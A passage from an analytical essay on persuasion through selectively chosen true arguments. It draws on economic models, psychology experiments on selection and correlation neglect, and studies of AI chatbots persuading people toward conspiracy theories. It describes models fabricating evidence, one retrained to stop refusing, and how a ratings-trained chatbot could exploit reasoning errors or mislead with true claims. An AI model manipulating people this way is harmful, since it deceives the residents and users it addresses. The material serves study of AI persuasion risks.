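Farina and colleagues trace economists' explanations of this sort of concealment to a 1985 model by Dye. They also cite field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene cards in which firms concealed more than the unravelling argument predicts. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, find that even hard evidence can mislead a fact-finder in court when the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence shows at face value.

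Most residents don't know that the chatbot has a library of arguments, so they can't tell how heavily it selects. The council could announce that the chatbot picks four arguments out of forty, but this would help less than it seems to. The staff wrote all forty in favour of the charge, and paid writers could do the same for almost any policy, so residents can't infer from the number how many good arguments there are against the charge.

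### An opponent with the same evidence

The Athenian court relied on an opponent to supply whatever a litigant left out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examine the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant information. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which issues are relevant and what the parties want. If she lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough. It helps her much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because she then needs less sophistication and knowledge.

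Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the condition under which the speakers together reveal all the facts: whatever the truth is, at least one of them must want it known.

Suppose a rival company can show results from the same ten trials. If there is no limit on how many it can show, it shows the seven negative ones, and even the naive listener ends up at 0.16. If each side may show only three, the naive listener sees three positives and three negatives, which cancel out and return her to 0.5. The wary listener also ends up at 0.5. She can infer that between three and seven trials were positive, but the chance of that is 82% whether or not the drug works. A rival limited to three trials therefore corrects the naive listener's mistake, but neither listener reaches the 0.16 that all ten trials support.

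The rival also needs access to the evidence. If only the drug company has the trial records, nobody else can produce the negative ones, and shopkeepers who oppose the council's charge may have no money for their own study. Sometimes neither side wants the truth known. If the charge would make little difference to traffic or trade, both the council and the shopkeepers have a reason not to say so.

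Letting the sides accuse each other of hiding facts can make the listener's decisions worse. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model two opposed parties who gather evidence and choose what to show a court. When each party can also cross-examine its opponent to persuade the court that the opponent withheld evidence, the court's decisions get worse unless there are suitable safeguards.

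Competition also affects whether tailoring hurts a careful listener. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) study firms and campaigns that learn about each person's preferences and use them to choose what to disclose. Both sides can gain from this. For example, a bus rider with time for one fact about the charge would probably rather hear about buses than about parking. Hoffmann and colleagues find that requiring consent for the use of personal data makes people better off only when competition is weak or lopsided, people are unwary of the data collection, and firms can charge each person a different price.

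### Which two facts to ask for

A listener who can hear only a few facts can still decide which ones would convince her. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) look for the rule that makes her decisions as accurate as possible, given that the speaker will say whatever would persuade her under that rule.

In one of their examples, each of five facts is equally likely to support the speaker or not, and all 32 possible combinations are equally likely. The listener wants to agree if at least three facts support the speaker, but the speaker can show her only two.

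If any two supporting facts convince her, she makes a mistake in the ten combinations where exactly two facts support him. If she agrees only when the two facts are neighbours on the list, such as the second and third, she makes a mistake in only five. In four of these, just two facts support him, and they happen to be neighbours. In the other, the first, third and fifth facts support him, so he deserves to win but has no neighbouring pair to show her.

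The best rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and requires both of the speaker's facts to come from the same group. A speaker with three supporting facts must have at least two in one group, so he can always make his case. A speaker with only two succeeds if both fall in the same group, which happens in four combinations. The rule therefore makes mistakes in four of 32 cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can make fewer. They suggest thinking of the facts as the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, where the listener should be convinced only by two women or two men.

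The listener is right to refuse Alice and Dan even after hearing their evidence, although they are as good a pair of witnesses as Alice and Beth. A speaker who knows the rule would offer Alice and Dan only if he had no pair that the rule accepts, which means that nobody else supports him. Glazer and Rubinstein show that in their model, when the number of possible situations is finite, the best rule is always one that the listener would still want to follow once the speaker has spoken.

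Another of their examples concerns how strong the evidence should be. A speaker claims that his average performance on two tasks was better than the population's, but he can reveal his rank on only one. The listener is wrong a quarter of the time if she accepts any rank in the top half, but only a sixth of the time if she requires one in the top third.

The listener makes slightly fewer mistakes when an opponent presents the second fact. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, one speaker presents a fact in his favour and the other answers with a fact in hers. The best rule for this debate makes three mistakes out of 32, one fewer than when a single speaker presents two facts. The rule specifies which replies count against which claims. People seem to have an intuition for such rules. Students in Tel Aviv imagined a friend praising the musician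 on the far left of a band, and about 66% thought it more persuasive to reply that the second musician from the left was terrible than that the fourth was. Choosing the fourth suggests that the second and third were good.

The listener can also take the choice away from the speaker. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who makes a claim about two aspects of a situation and a listener who checks one of them. Their later paper explains that the listener often does better by picking the aspect at random, because a speaker who doesn't know which one she will check has to be careful about both.

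A resident could partly apply these rules by naming the three cities most like her own and asking the chatbot for good results from two of them, which is a harder test than letting it pick any two cities. But the rules depend on knowing what the possible facts are, and a resident who knew that much about congestion charges might not need the chatbot.

### Evidence made to order

In the cases so far, the evidence already existed and the speaker chose only what to show. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published a model, now called Bayesian persuasion, in which the speaker designs the evidence. The speaker publicly commits to a test before anyone knows the answer, and the listener sees both the test and its result.

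Suppose a regulator again starts at 50% but approves a drug only if she is at least 80% sure that it works. Three positive trials out of ten would move her to 54%, so she would refuse. A perfect test would get the drug approved half the time. The company can raise that to 62.5% with a test that always comes out positive if the drug works and comes out positive 25% of the time if it doesn't, because a positive result then makes her exactly 80% sure.

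She knows exactly how the company designed the test and reasons perfectly, but a fifth of the drugs she approves still don't work. She is no better off than if she had refused them all, because she is indifferent between approving and refusing a drug with an 80% chance of working.

In general, a listener's beliefs after the test must average out to what she believed before it, and any set of beliefs that does so is possible. The best the company can do is found from a graph of its chance of approval against the regulator's belief, which is 0 up to a belief of 0.8 and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve that lies on or above this graph gives the company's best chance of approval for each belief the regulator might start with. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.8, so for a regulator who starts at 0.5, the best chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

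The company can gain because the regulator's approval is all or nothing. If her support rose in proportion to her belief, the company could gain nothing on average. The council's chatbot is roughly in this proportional case, because its reward is the average rise in residents' ratings on a 0 to 100 scale. If residents were careful and their ratings rose in proportion to their beliefs, no choice of arguments could raise those ratings on average across good and bad policies. A referendum is different because it matters only whether each resident is convinced enough to vote yes.

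A content-only restriction doesn't stop somebody from designing the evidence to favor one side. The council could measure air quality only on the street where the charge is most likely to help, and the library would report the result accurately in flat prose.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* applies this theory to AI. The sender and the receiver are both language models, as in the training described earlier. The sender's score, which is also its training reward, is the change in the receiver's stance on a seven-point scale. Frontier models made consistent gains, and stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained more.

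In training, unlike in Kamenica and Gentzkow's set-up, the sender learns the true state before it writes, and the receiver gets only the message, with no account of how the sender chooses what to reveal. That makes the sender more like the drug company with its ten trials than like the designer of a test. To check that the receiver reasonably stood in for a rational listener, the researchers had 45 people review 149 conversations, and its beliefs generally moved in sensible directions and by sensible amounts. But a listener's beliefs can move sensibly in this sense even if the listener doesn't allow for selection. On a scale this fine, the sender could gain little on average from a fully careful receiver, so the receivers were probably taking much of what they read at face value.

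### Real studies, chosen by a propagandist

Selection can do far more damage when it continues for years and the listener doesn't allow for it. In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized favourable research on smoking and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether such selective sharing can work without fraud or influence over scientists.

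The scientists in the model choose between two actions, such as an old treatment and a new one. The old one succeeds 50% of the time. The new one is slightly better, but they don't know that. In each round, every scientist tries whichever treatment they think is better a set number of times, shares the results with their neighbours in a network, and updates by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment. They run no tests, but they hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way. A propagandist watches all the scientists and shows the policy makers only the results that favour the old treatment.

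Every result is real, and the propagandist has no contact with the scientists. Yet under many settings, the scientists become convinced of the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite. The policy makers' beliefs lag only slightly behind the scientists' when there is no propagandist. Policy makers are harder to deceive when they listen to more scientists directly.

The propagandist depends on small studies. If the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, a study of ten patients has a 26% chance of finding more failures than successes. For a study of 100 patients the chance is about 13%, and for one of 1,000 it is below 0.1%. A field that runs many small studies will therefore keep producing true results that support the wrong conclusion.

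Weatherall and colleagues describe their policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. That description is generous, because the policy makers treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. They may also count a study twice, once when the scientist shares it and again when the propagandist does. A wary listener who knew what the propagandist was doing would discount most of those results, so the model shows how selection affects people who apply Bayes' rule correctly but ignore how the evidence was selected.

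The tobacco industry also paid for research and published only the results it liked. In the model, this is often less effective than sharing other people's work, although it requires much more interference. Weatherall and colleagues also find that journalists who try to be fair by reporting both sides of a scientific question can mislead the public in much the same way as the propagandist. A chatbot instructed to cite one study for each side could easily do the same.

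## Which reasoning errors a choice of arguments can exploit

The policy makers in that model ignore how the evidence they see was selected because Weatherall and colleagues programmed them to. Real people often make the same mistake, along with several others that a persuader can exploit just by choosing arguments. The council's chatbot would need no information about these errors to exploit them, because training rewards any argument that raises the ratings, even if residents give it more weight than it deserves.

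### Forgetting what was left out

Selection neglect is economists' term for taking selected evidence at face value. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, measured it in a task where everyone knew how the evidence was selected. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants in Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A program then revealed at least three more numbers. If the guess was "above", it revealed all the remaining numbers over 100, and added low ones only if needed to reach three.

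Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Someone who guessed "above" and ended up with four numbers could therefore work out that the two hidden ones were low, about 70 each. In one round, the four visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110. Their average is 130, but adding two 70s brings it down to 110. A control group saw the same four numbers with two 70s beside them, and its average answer was 109.8. The group that had to infer the hidden numbers gave an average answer of 119.4, almost halfway from 110 to the 130 they would get by ignoring those numbers.

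Enke scored the error from 0, for correctly allowing for the hidden numbers, to 1, for averaging only the visible ones. Over eight rounds, people scored about 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group, depending on the method of analysis. Few of them made a steady partial correction, since 87% of those who used a consistent method either got the answer exactly right or ignored the hidden numbers completely. In the example of the drug company that shows three positive trials out of ten, a listener who correctly allowed for the other seven would put the probability that the drug works at 0.54, while one who ignored them would put it at 0.77.

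To exploit this error, the chatbot would cite the best result out of many, such as the city where traffic fell furthest. It would also learn to choose subjects where results vary widely. Suppose twenty cities have tried a charge, and their results follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the best result will be about 9 points better than the average. If it is 1 point, the best result will be only about 2 points better. A resident who forgets the other nineteen cities will therefore be most impressed when the results vary most.

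Enke ran further versions to find out why people make the mistake. In one, the program picked the visible numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct, and people only had to remember that the hidden numbers would average 100. Many still averaged only the visible numbers. In another, an on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. It seems many people can make the correction but don't think of it.

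A third comparison is more of a problem for the content-only restriction. Enke made the visible numbers either simple (all the high ones were 130) or messy (104, 114, 128 and so on). The hidden numbers were equally easy to work out in both versions, because anyone who had guessed "above" knew that they were all 70. The messy numbers still raised neglect by about 0.2 to 0.3, apparently because the arithmetic used up people's attention. A chatbot could learn to choose arguments with fiddly statistics that have the same effect, and writing them in flat prose would not prevent this.

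People who first completed six practice rounds, with the right answer given after each pair, also did no better than people who hadn't practiced. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the results of others. The error was worse when the others were more sophisticated, presumably because good investors produce a more flattering set of results.

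### Too little suspicion of silence

A resident can also misjudge a subject the chatbot never mentions. According to the unravelling argument, she should assume the worst about anything a well-informed speaker withholds. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or say nothing.

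Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

A sender can gain by hiding more from a trusting receiver than from a wary one. Suppose the council has studied the charge's effect on shops, residents know this, and the result is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). If a resident takes silence to mean an average result of 3, the council gains by hiding a 1 or a 2. Those results average 1.5, so she overrates them by 1.5 points on average. If a warier resident takes silence to mean a 2, the council gains only by hiding a 1.

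The senders in the experiment had to guess how trusting people would be, whereas a chatbot can learn this from the ratings. If residents rarely treat its silence about shops as evidence against the charge, arguments about other subjects will score better. Enke's reminder suggests that the chatbot could also learn to avoid even good arguments that bring shops to mind. An argument about wider pavements on the high street, for example, might make a resident think of shopkeepers and ask about them.

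Residents would probably find it hard to learn to allow for what the chatbot leaves out, because nobody tells them what it was and they may talk to it only once. A player in a laboratory can find out what the sender was hiding and adjust in the next round.

### Counting one finding several times

Suppose the council's traffic model predicts 12% fewer cars. The staff can use this forecast to write separate arguments about journey times, air quality, bus punctuality and road deaths. It is fair to list all four benefits, but they rest on the same forecast, and if it is wrong, all four may fail to arrive. Someone who treats them as four independent findings will be too confident that at least one of the benefits will arrive.

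Enke and Zimmermann studied this error in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by giving people four reports about an unknown number. One group received four independent estimates. The other received one independent estimate, then three reports that each averaged that estimate with a new one. Anyone in the second group who simply averages the four reports gives the first estimate five eighths of the weight, when it should get a quarter.

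In one round of a later version, the four underlying estimates were 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. The second group saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, which average 442. This group could recover the original estimates by doubling each of the last three numbers and subtracting 810. The median answer was 75 in the group with independent estimates and 208.5 in the second group.

Scores in the main experiment are on a scale like Enke's, where 1 means ignoring the overlap completely. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent ones. Answers did not improve over the ten rounds.

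Counting the same evidence more than once can change a belief a lot. A single positive trial of the drug should raise a listener's belief that it works from 0.5 to 0.6. If the company describes that trial in three ways and she mistakes the descriptions for three separate trials, her belief will rise to 0.77, the same as if she had taken the company's three selected trials at face value.

A chatbot can exploit this error by choosing arguments with a common source, and an editor who checks the library one entry at a time won't notice. The chatbot may do this even without being trained on combinations of arguments. If the traffic model is optimistic, every argument based on it will look good, and a chatbot that picks the four highest scorers may pick all of them.

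### Judging a case by its length

People also use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging how strong a case is. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) suggest in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people learn a rule that "length implies strength", because good cases often come with longer and more detailed arguments. They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1984) in which readers who seemed to be relying on such rules agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

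Petty and Cacioppo's message proposed a new exam that students would have to pass to graduate. According to a Japanese summary, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, some participants read that it would begin the following year and others that it would begin in ten years, too late to affect them. The researchers also used ratings from a pilot study to vary whether the arguments were strong or weak. The number of arguments mattered among students the exam would not affect, but the quality did not. Among students it would affect, quality mattered, and adding weak arguments made the message less persuasive.

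In a presentation on this research, Petty (2020) says people who are not thinking hard are liable to "simply count the number of items of information". Similarly, one explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offered for the success of fact-heavy AI is that people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

An earlier experiment, Chaiken (1980), complicates the idea that inattentive people count arguments. Six arguments changed opinions more than two did among people who expected to discuss the subject later. This is easy to explain if the arguments were good, since careful readers should find six good reasons more convincing than two. Among people who expected to discuss something else, the number of arguments made no difference, but a likable speaker was more persuasive. Perhaps inattentive people use whichever shortcut is easiest, and judging Chaiken's speaker was easier than counting arguments.

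If so, fixing delivery could make counting more common. An inattentive resident can't go by how likable the speaker is when a chatbot has a flat, impersonal style, but she can still see how much material it presents. No experiment here tests this directly.

The council's chatbot always shows four arguments, which limits the effect. But entries of the same length could still contain different numbers of claims. A chatbot rewarded for ratings might then favour an argument with nine small figures over one with a single decisive figure. To prevent this, the staff would have to standardize the number of claims as well as words.

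### A single case against the totals

A base rate is how common something is in general, and people often neglect it when they have a particular case in front of them. The standard illustration is a problem by Tversky and Kahneman about a hit-and-run accident. In a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness says that the cab was blue. Tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the cab was blue is

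(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41

The typical answer was 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy. People made this mistake even though they had just read the base rate.

The equivalent argument for the charge is the case of the six-year-old with asthma. If residents tend to judge by a single case, the chatbot will learn to choose this one over the hospital totals. The cab problem suggests that many readers will ignore the totals even if the same entry includes them, as the plain Mill Street argument does.

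Memory makes this worse. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, by Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, found that the effect of statistics on people's beliefs faded by nearly three quarters over a single day, while the effect of anecdotes about individual cases faded by about a third. A resident who at first weighs the child and the totals sensibly may remember mainly the child the next day.

The council measures ratings straight after the conversation, so it would not specifically reward its chatbot for choosing arguments with lasting effects. If it measured them a week later, which sounds more responsible, it would reward whatever people remember, and that could favour stories.

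### Arguments that fit what someone already believes

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty descriptions of the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and better conducted. Both sides then reported holding their original views more strongly.

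It is reasonable to have some extra doubt about surprising claims. Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time reports something a resident already thinks is 90% likely. She should now be 97% sure of it. If she had thought it 10% likely, she should be only 31% sure. The mistake is to decide that a study must be good because it agrees with a belief, and then to treat the study as independent support for that belief.

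For a resident who already favours the charge, the chatbot can choose almost any argument. An opponent is harder to persuade because most of the library contradicts her view, but the chatbot can look for an argument that fits something else she believes. If she thinks the suburbs get all the benefits of the city and pay for none of them, it can tell her that 60% of the drivers who would pay the charge live outside the city. She is likely to accept this quickly, and may not think to ask whether those drivers would stop coming to the city's shops.

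### How personalization returns through the arguments

To pick that argument, the chatbot has to know something about her. Moral reframing is a general version of the method. Feinberg and Willer appealed to patriotism to make conservatives more supportive of same-sex marriage. They start from the idea that liberals and conservatives weigh moral values differently. Liberals tend to care most about fairness and protecting people from harm, while conservatives also care a good deal about loyalty, authority and purity.

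People rarely fit their moral arguments to the listener's values without help. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, fewer than one in ten appealed to conservative values, and most argued from their own. So an AI that reliably found the right moral argument for each listener would do something that ordinary campaigners mostly fail to do.

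A chatbot could personalize its message by choosing arguments from the library, even if all of them were written in the same style. It could tell a socialist that the charge on driving helps poor households, most of which have no car; a libertarian that it makes people pay for what they use; and a churchwarden that it protects the cathedral's stonework from exhaust. This would personalize the message as thoroughly as changing the tone. The tuition-fee chatbot similarly used a personality test to choose its arguments.

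Each of the three residents gets a reason she cares about, which is a point in favour of tailoring, but she loses the chance to compare it with the reasons the others get. Suppose the chatbot tells bus riders that the charge will raise £20 million for new routes and tells cyclists that it will clear the cars off the road. Both forecasts might be accurate for some level of the charge, but they are in tension, because a driver who stays at home pays nothing. Somebody at a public meeting would notice this. When everyone has a separate conversation, each argument goes to the people least likely to raise the objection contained in the other.

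Tailoring could also exploit differences in how people reason. In Enke's experiments, people neglected selection less if they had better school grades, and also if they took longer to answer. A chatbot with access to residents' reply times might learn to give the best-of-twenty-cities argument to those who reply quickly and a sounder argument to those who reply slowly. It could learn this without anyone designing it to, as long as reply times were part of the information it uses to choose arguments.

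In the large UK experiments, neither a moral-reframing prompt nor a profile of the listener increased persuasion much. But an instruction to appeal to someone's values is crude compared with training on thousands of conversations, so these results only weakly limit what a trained selector could do.

### Evidence that people can weigh arguments

Despite these errors, people can respond to the quality of an argument. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, gave undergraduates strong or weak arguments for something they opposed, from either an expert or a non-expert source. When the issue affected the students personally, the quality of the arguments determined how far they were persuaded. The source's expertise mattered mainly when the issue didn't affect them.

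This helps the council, since many residents would have to pay the charge. When the audience is attentive, weak arguments lower the ratings, so training pushes the chatbot toward better ones. But the same chatbot will also talk to people who are only passing the time.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) discusses how researchers in this tradition class an argument as "strong" if it produces favourable thoughts in a test audience. The finding that strong arguments persuade attentive people is therefore partly true by definition, and a quite bad argument could pass the test.

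*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* adds that the standard materials mix up how well an argument supports its claim with how attractive the claimed result is. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied these separately and found that texts promising more desirable effects were more persuasive. Readers are right to care how desirable a result is, but desirable results are easy to promise. An optimizer could persuade attentive readers by choosing the arguments with the most attractive forecasts, even if other forecasts are more probable.

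Better incentives alone don't seem to fix the statistical errors. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, the median score for ignoring the overlap fell only from 0.68 to 0.65. A simpler version of the task brought the median down to 0. In the version published in 2017, they conclude that most participants had the mathematical skills to get the right answer, and that directing their attention to the overlap had large effects.

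These errors are fairly easy to correct for someone who wants to. A chatbot trained to raise ratings has the opposite incentive, and the laboratory corrections may also be weaker in real conversations. Enke's participants knew roughly how low the hidden numbers were, but if a website reminds a resident that other arguments exist, she still won't know what they are or how good they are.

### What flat delivery does and doesn't prevent

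Enke's participants, like Enke and Zimmermann's, saw plain numbers on a screen, with no persuasive tone or story. Enke's still ignored hidden evidence, and Enke and Zimmermann's still counted the same evidence twice. An AI could therefore exploit both errors through its choice of arguments alone, and fixing tone, wording and layout would not reduce them. The same is true of misplaced trust in silence, because a subject that never comes up has no delivery.

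The other errors depend more on what the developer fixes. An AI can exploit people's tendency to judge a position by how many arguments support it only if that number can vary, so a strict limit on both arguments and claims would remove most of the opportunity. Single cases are probably somewhat less persuasive in flat prose, because "one six-year-old has gone to hospital twice" barely tells a story, but the cab problem shows that people can neglect a base rate even without vivid detail.

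The chatbot can match arguments to a listener's beliefs and values even when delivery is fixed, but it needs information about the listener to do so. If everyone must get the same four arguments, it can exploit only the beliefs that most residents share. In a city where most people think alike, knowing those shared beliefs may be nearly as useful as knowing each resident personally.

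## Experiments with AI persuaders told to use only true claims

Most of the evidence on these reasoning errors comes from puzzles and questionnaires, in which no AI chooses the arguments. Testing what a skilled persuader can do with only true claims requires restricting a real AI system to such claims and having it talk to people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

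Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against the theory, and afterwards the person rated the sentence again. Starting with undecided people makes the comparison fair, since committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways.

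In the first two studies, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The first used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to stop refusing requests. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, which still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The third study used the ordinary model again, but without permission to invent evidence. Its prompt required the model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

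| Chatbot | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: retrained GPT-4o, free to lie | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Study 2: ordinary GPT-4o, free to lie | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3: ordinary GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

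An AI fact-checker with web access rated 91% of the theories false. A model that could lie was therefore about as good at promoting mostly false theories as at debunking them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence. In the first study, people also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased. Debunking did have one advantage, in that 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

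### Why the truthful version persuaded less

The instruction to be truthful cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against one. The chatbot wrote about the same number of words per conversation in the second and third studies and made about the same number of concrete claims (12.6 and 12.0), so the drop was not caused by it saying less.

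Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. This happened 14.8% of the time, and those conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model often started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by nearly 8 points, 64% of its effect when it was free to lie. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the refusals and reversals, but by their figures these explain a little under half of it. If every conversation had raised belief by 8 points, the average would have been about 3 points higher, but still 4 points below the second study's. Even 8 points may overestimate what true claims can do for a typical theory, because the model probably didn't argue for the theories that were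 hardest to support.

The researchers recruited people for each study separately instead of randomly assigning them to a truthful or an untruthful chatbot, which weakens the comparison. The average age was 59 in the second study and 48 in the third. But the effect of arguing against the theories barely changed, so differences between the samples probably aren't the main explanation.

It is less clear that a truth rule would weaken a chatbot on an ordinary political question. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. One likely reason for the contrast is that a policy such as the congestion charge has many true arguments on each side, while a false conspiracy theory has few. The council's staff can easily find forty accurate arguments for the charge, so checking them for truth would do little to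 weaken the chatbot.

The council's chatbot could also only pick from forty arguments for the charge, so it couldn't change sides as GPT-4o did, however weak the case was. GPT-4o wrote its own replies, so it could argue the opposite side when the facts supported it. The library makes the system easier to inspect, but it removes the ability to change sides, a safeguard that accounted for much of the improvement in the third study.

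### True claims and false conclusions

Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of an argument, whether each claim in it is true, from its "global" truth, whether the conclusion it supports is true. They suggest the two may be only weakly related. A persuader can emphasize suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they imply a false third claim.

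A model could argue that the Moon landing was a hoax, for instance, by saying that the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union and that NASA erased its original recordings of the first moonwalk. Both statements are true, but the model would leave out that copies of the television broadcast survive and that NASA routinely reused its tapes. A fact-checker who went through the message line by line would find no false statements.

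Even when GPT-4o was free to lie, most of its claims for the theories were accurate. In the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 points in the second, close to the average for all conversations. In the third study, it raised belief by only 5.1 points.

Accurate conversations persuaded so well in the first two studies that the loss of false claims may not explain why the chatbot was less persuasive in the third. Its prompt also asked for logical accuracy, so the model may have added context or drawn more cautious conclusions. Without that instruction, a model could state correct facts and still draw conclusions they don't support. This is a guess, since the researchers selected the accurate conversations afterwards, and the most accurate quarter of one study may not be as accurate as the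 most accurate quarter of another. But if it is right, checking that each entry in the council's library is true would protect residents less than the third study suggests.

True claims are also harder to correct. After people had talked to a chatbot that argued for their theory, the researchers told them that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, this lowered people's belief in the theory to 5.8 points below where it had started. The person who had been 99% sure about the aircraft fell to 10%. If the first chatbot had made only true claims, the second would have had no false claims to rebut and would have had to work out what the first had left out.

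### Four models with permission to lie

The fourth study assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four leading models of the time. The models all had their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
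| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and openly refused in another 16% of conversations. Even without the truth instruction, it behaved much like GPT-4o did with it, but to a greater degree. A developer can evidently build a model that resists being used this way, but customers can't assume that a model will, given how the other three companies' models behaved.

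Among the three models that complied, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, but the result does not support the idea that a persuader needs a high proportion of false claims.

People were more careful about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, the researchers had them write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, although belief had risen by more than 20. The council's chatbot gets its reward from private ratings, which are easier to change than what people will say publicly.

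### How people mislead each other with the truth

Costello and colleagues compare their truthful chatbot's behaviour to paltering, which means misleading someone using only true statements. Psychologists have studied it in negotiations between people. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying outright, which involves a false statement, and from deceiving by omission, which involves staying silent and letting a mistaken belief stand. In January 1998, for example, President Clinton told an interviewer that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. His statement was literally true because the relationship had ended months earlier.

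In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land that would be worth far more to a commercial developer than to a housebuilder. Each student asked a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers, whether the planned development was commercial. Some buyers admitted that it was, and others falsely said they would build housing. A third group replied with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

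Students who heard the truth were willing to sell for $53.6 million on average. Those who heard the palter would accept $46.5 million, not significantly more than the $45.2 million that those who heard the lie would accept. Although they had asked a direct question and received an answer to a different one, only 8% of the students who heard the palter thought that the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 92% of those who heard the truth and 3% of those who heard the lie.

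They also trusted the palterer as much as other students trusted the honest buyer, until the researchers revealed the plan. After that, the students rated the palterer about as dishonest as the liar.

People seem more comfortable with paltering (misleading someone with true statements) than its victims' reactions justify. Rogers and colleagues had 550 people imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. When the choice was between telling the truth and saying that the car had never had problems, 55% lied. When the choice was between telling the truth and misleading the buyer by saying, truthfully, that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before, 71% misled the buyer, even though this gave them a lower chance of earning a bonus than the lie did. A rule against false statements therefore bans the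 form of deception that people already find harder to justify.

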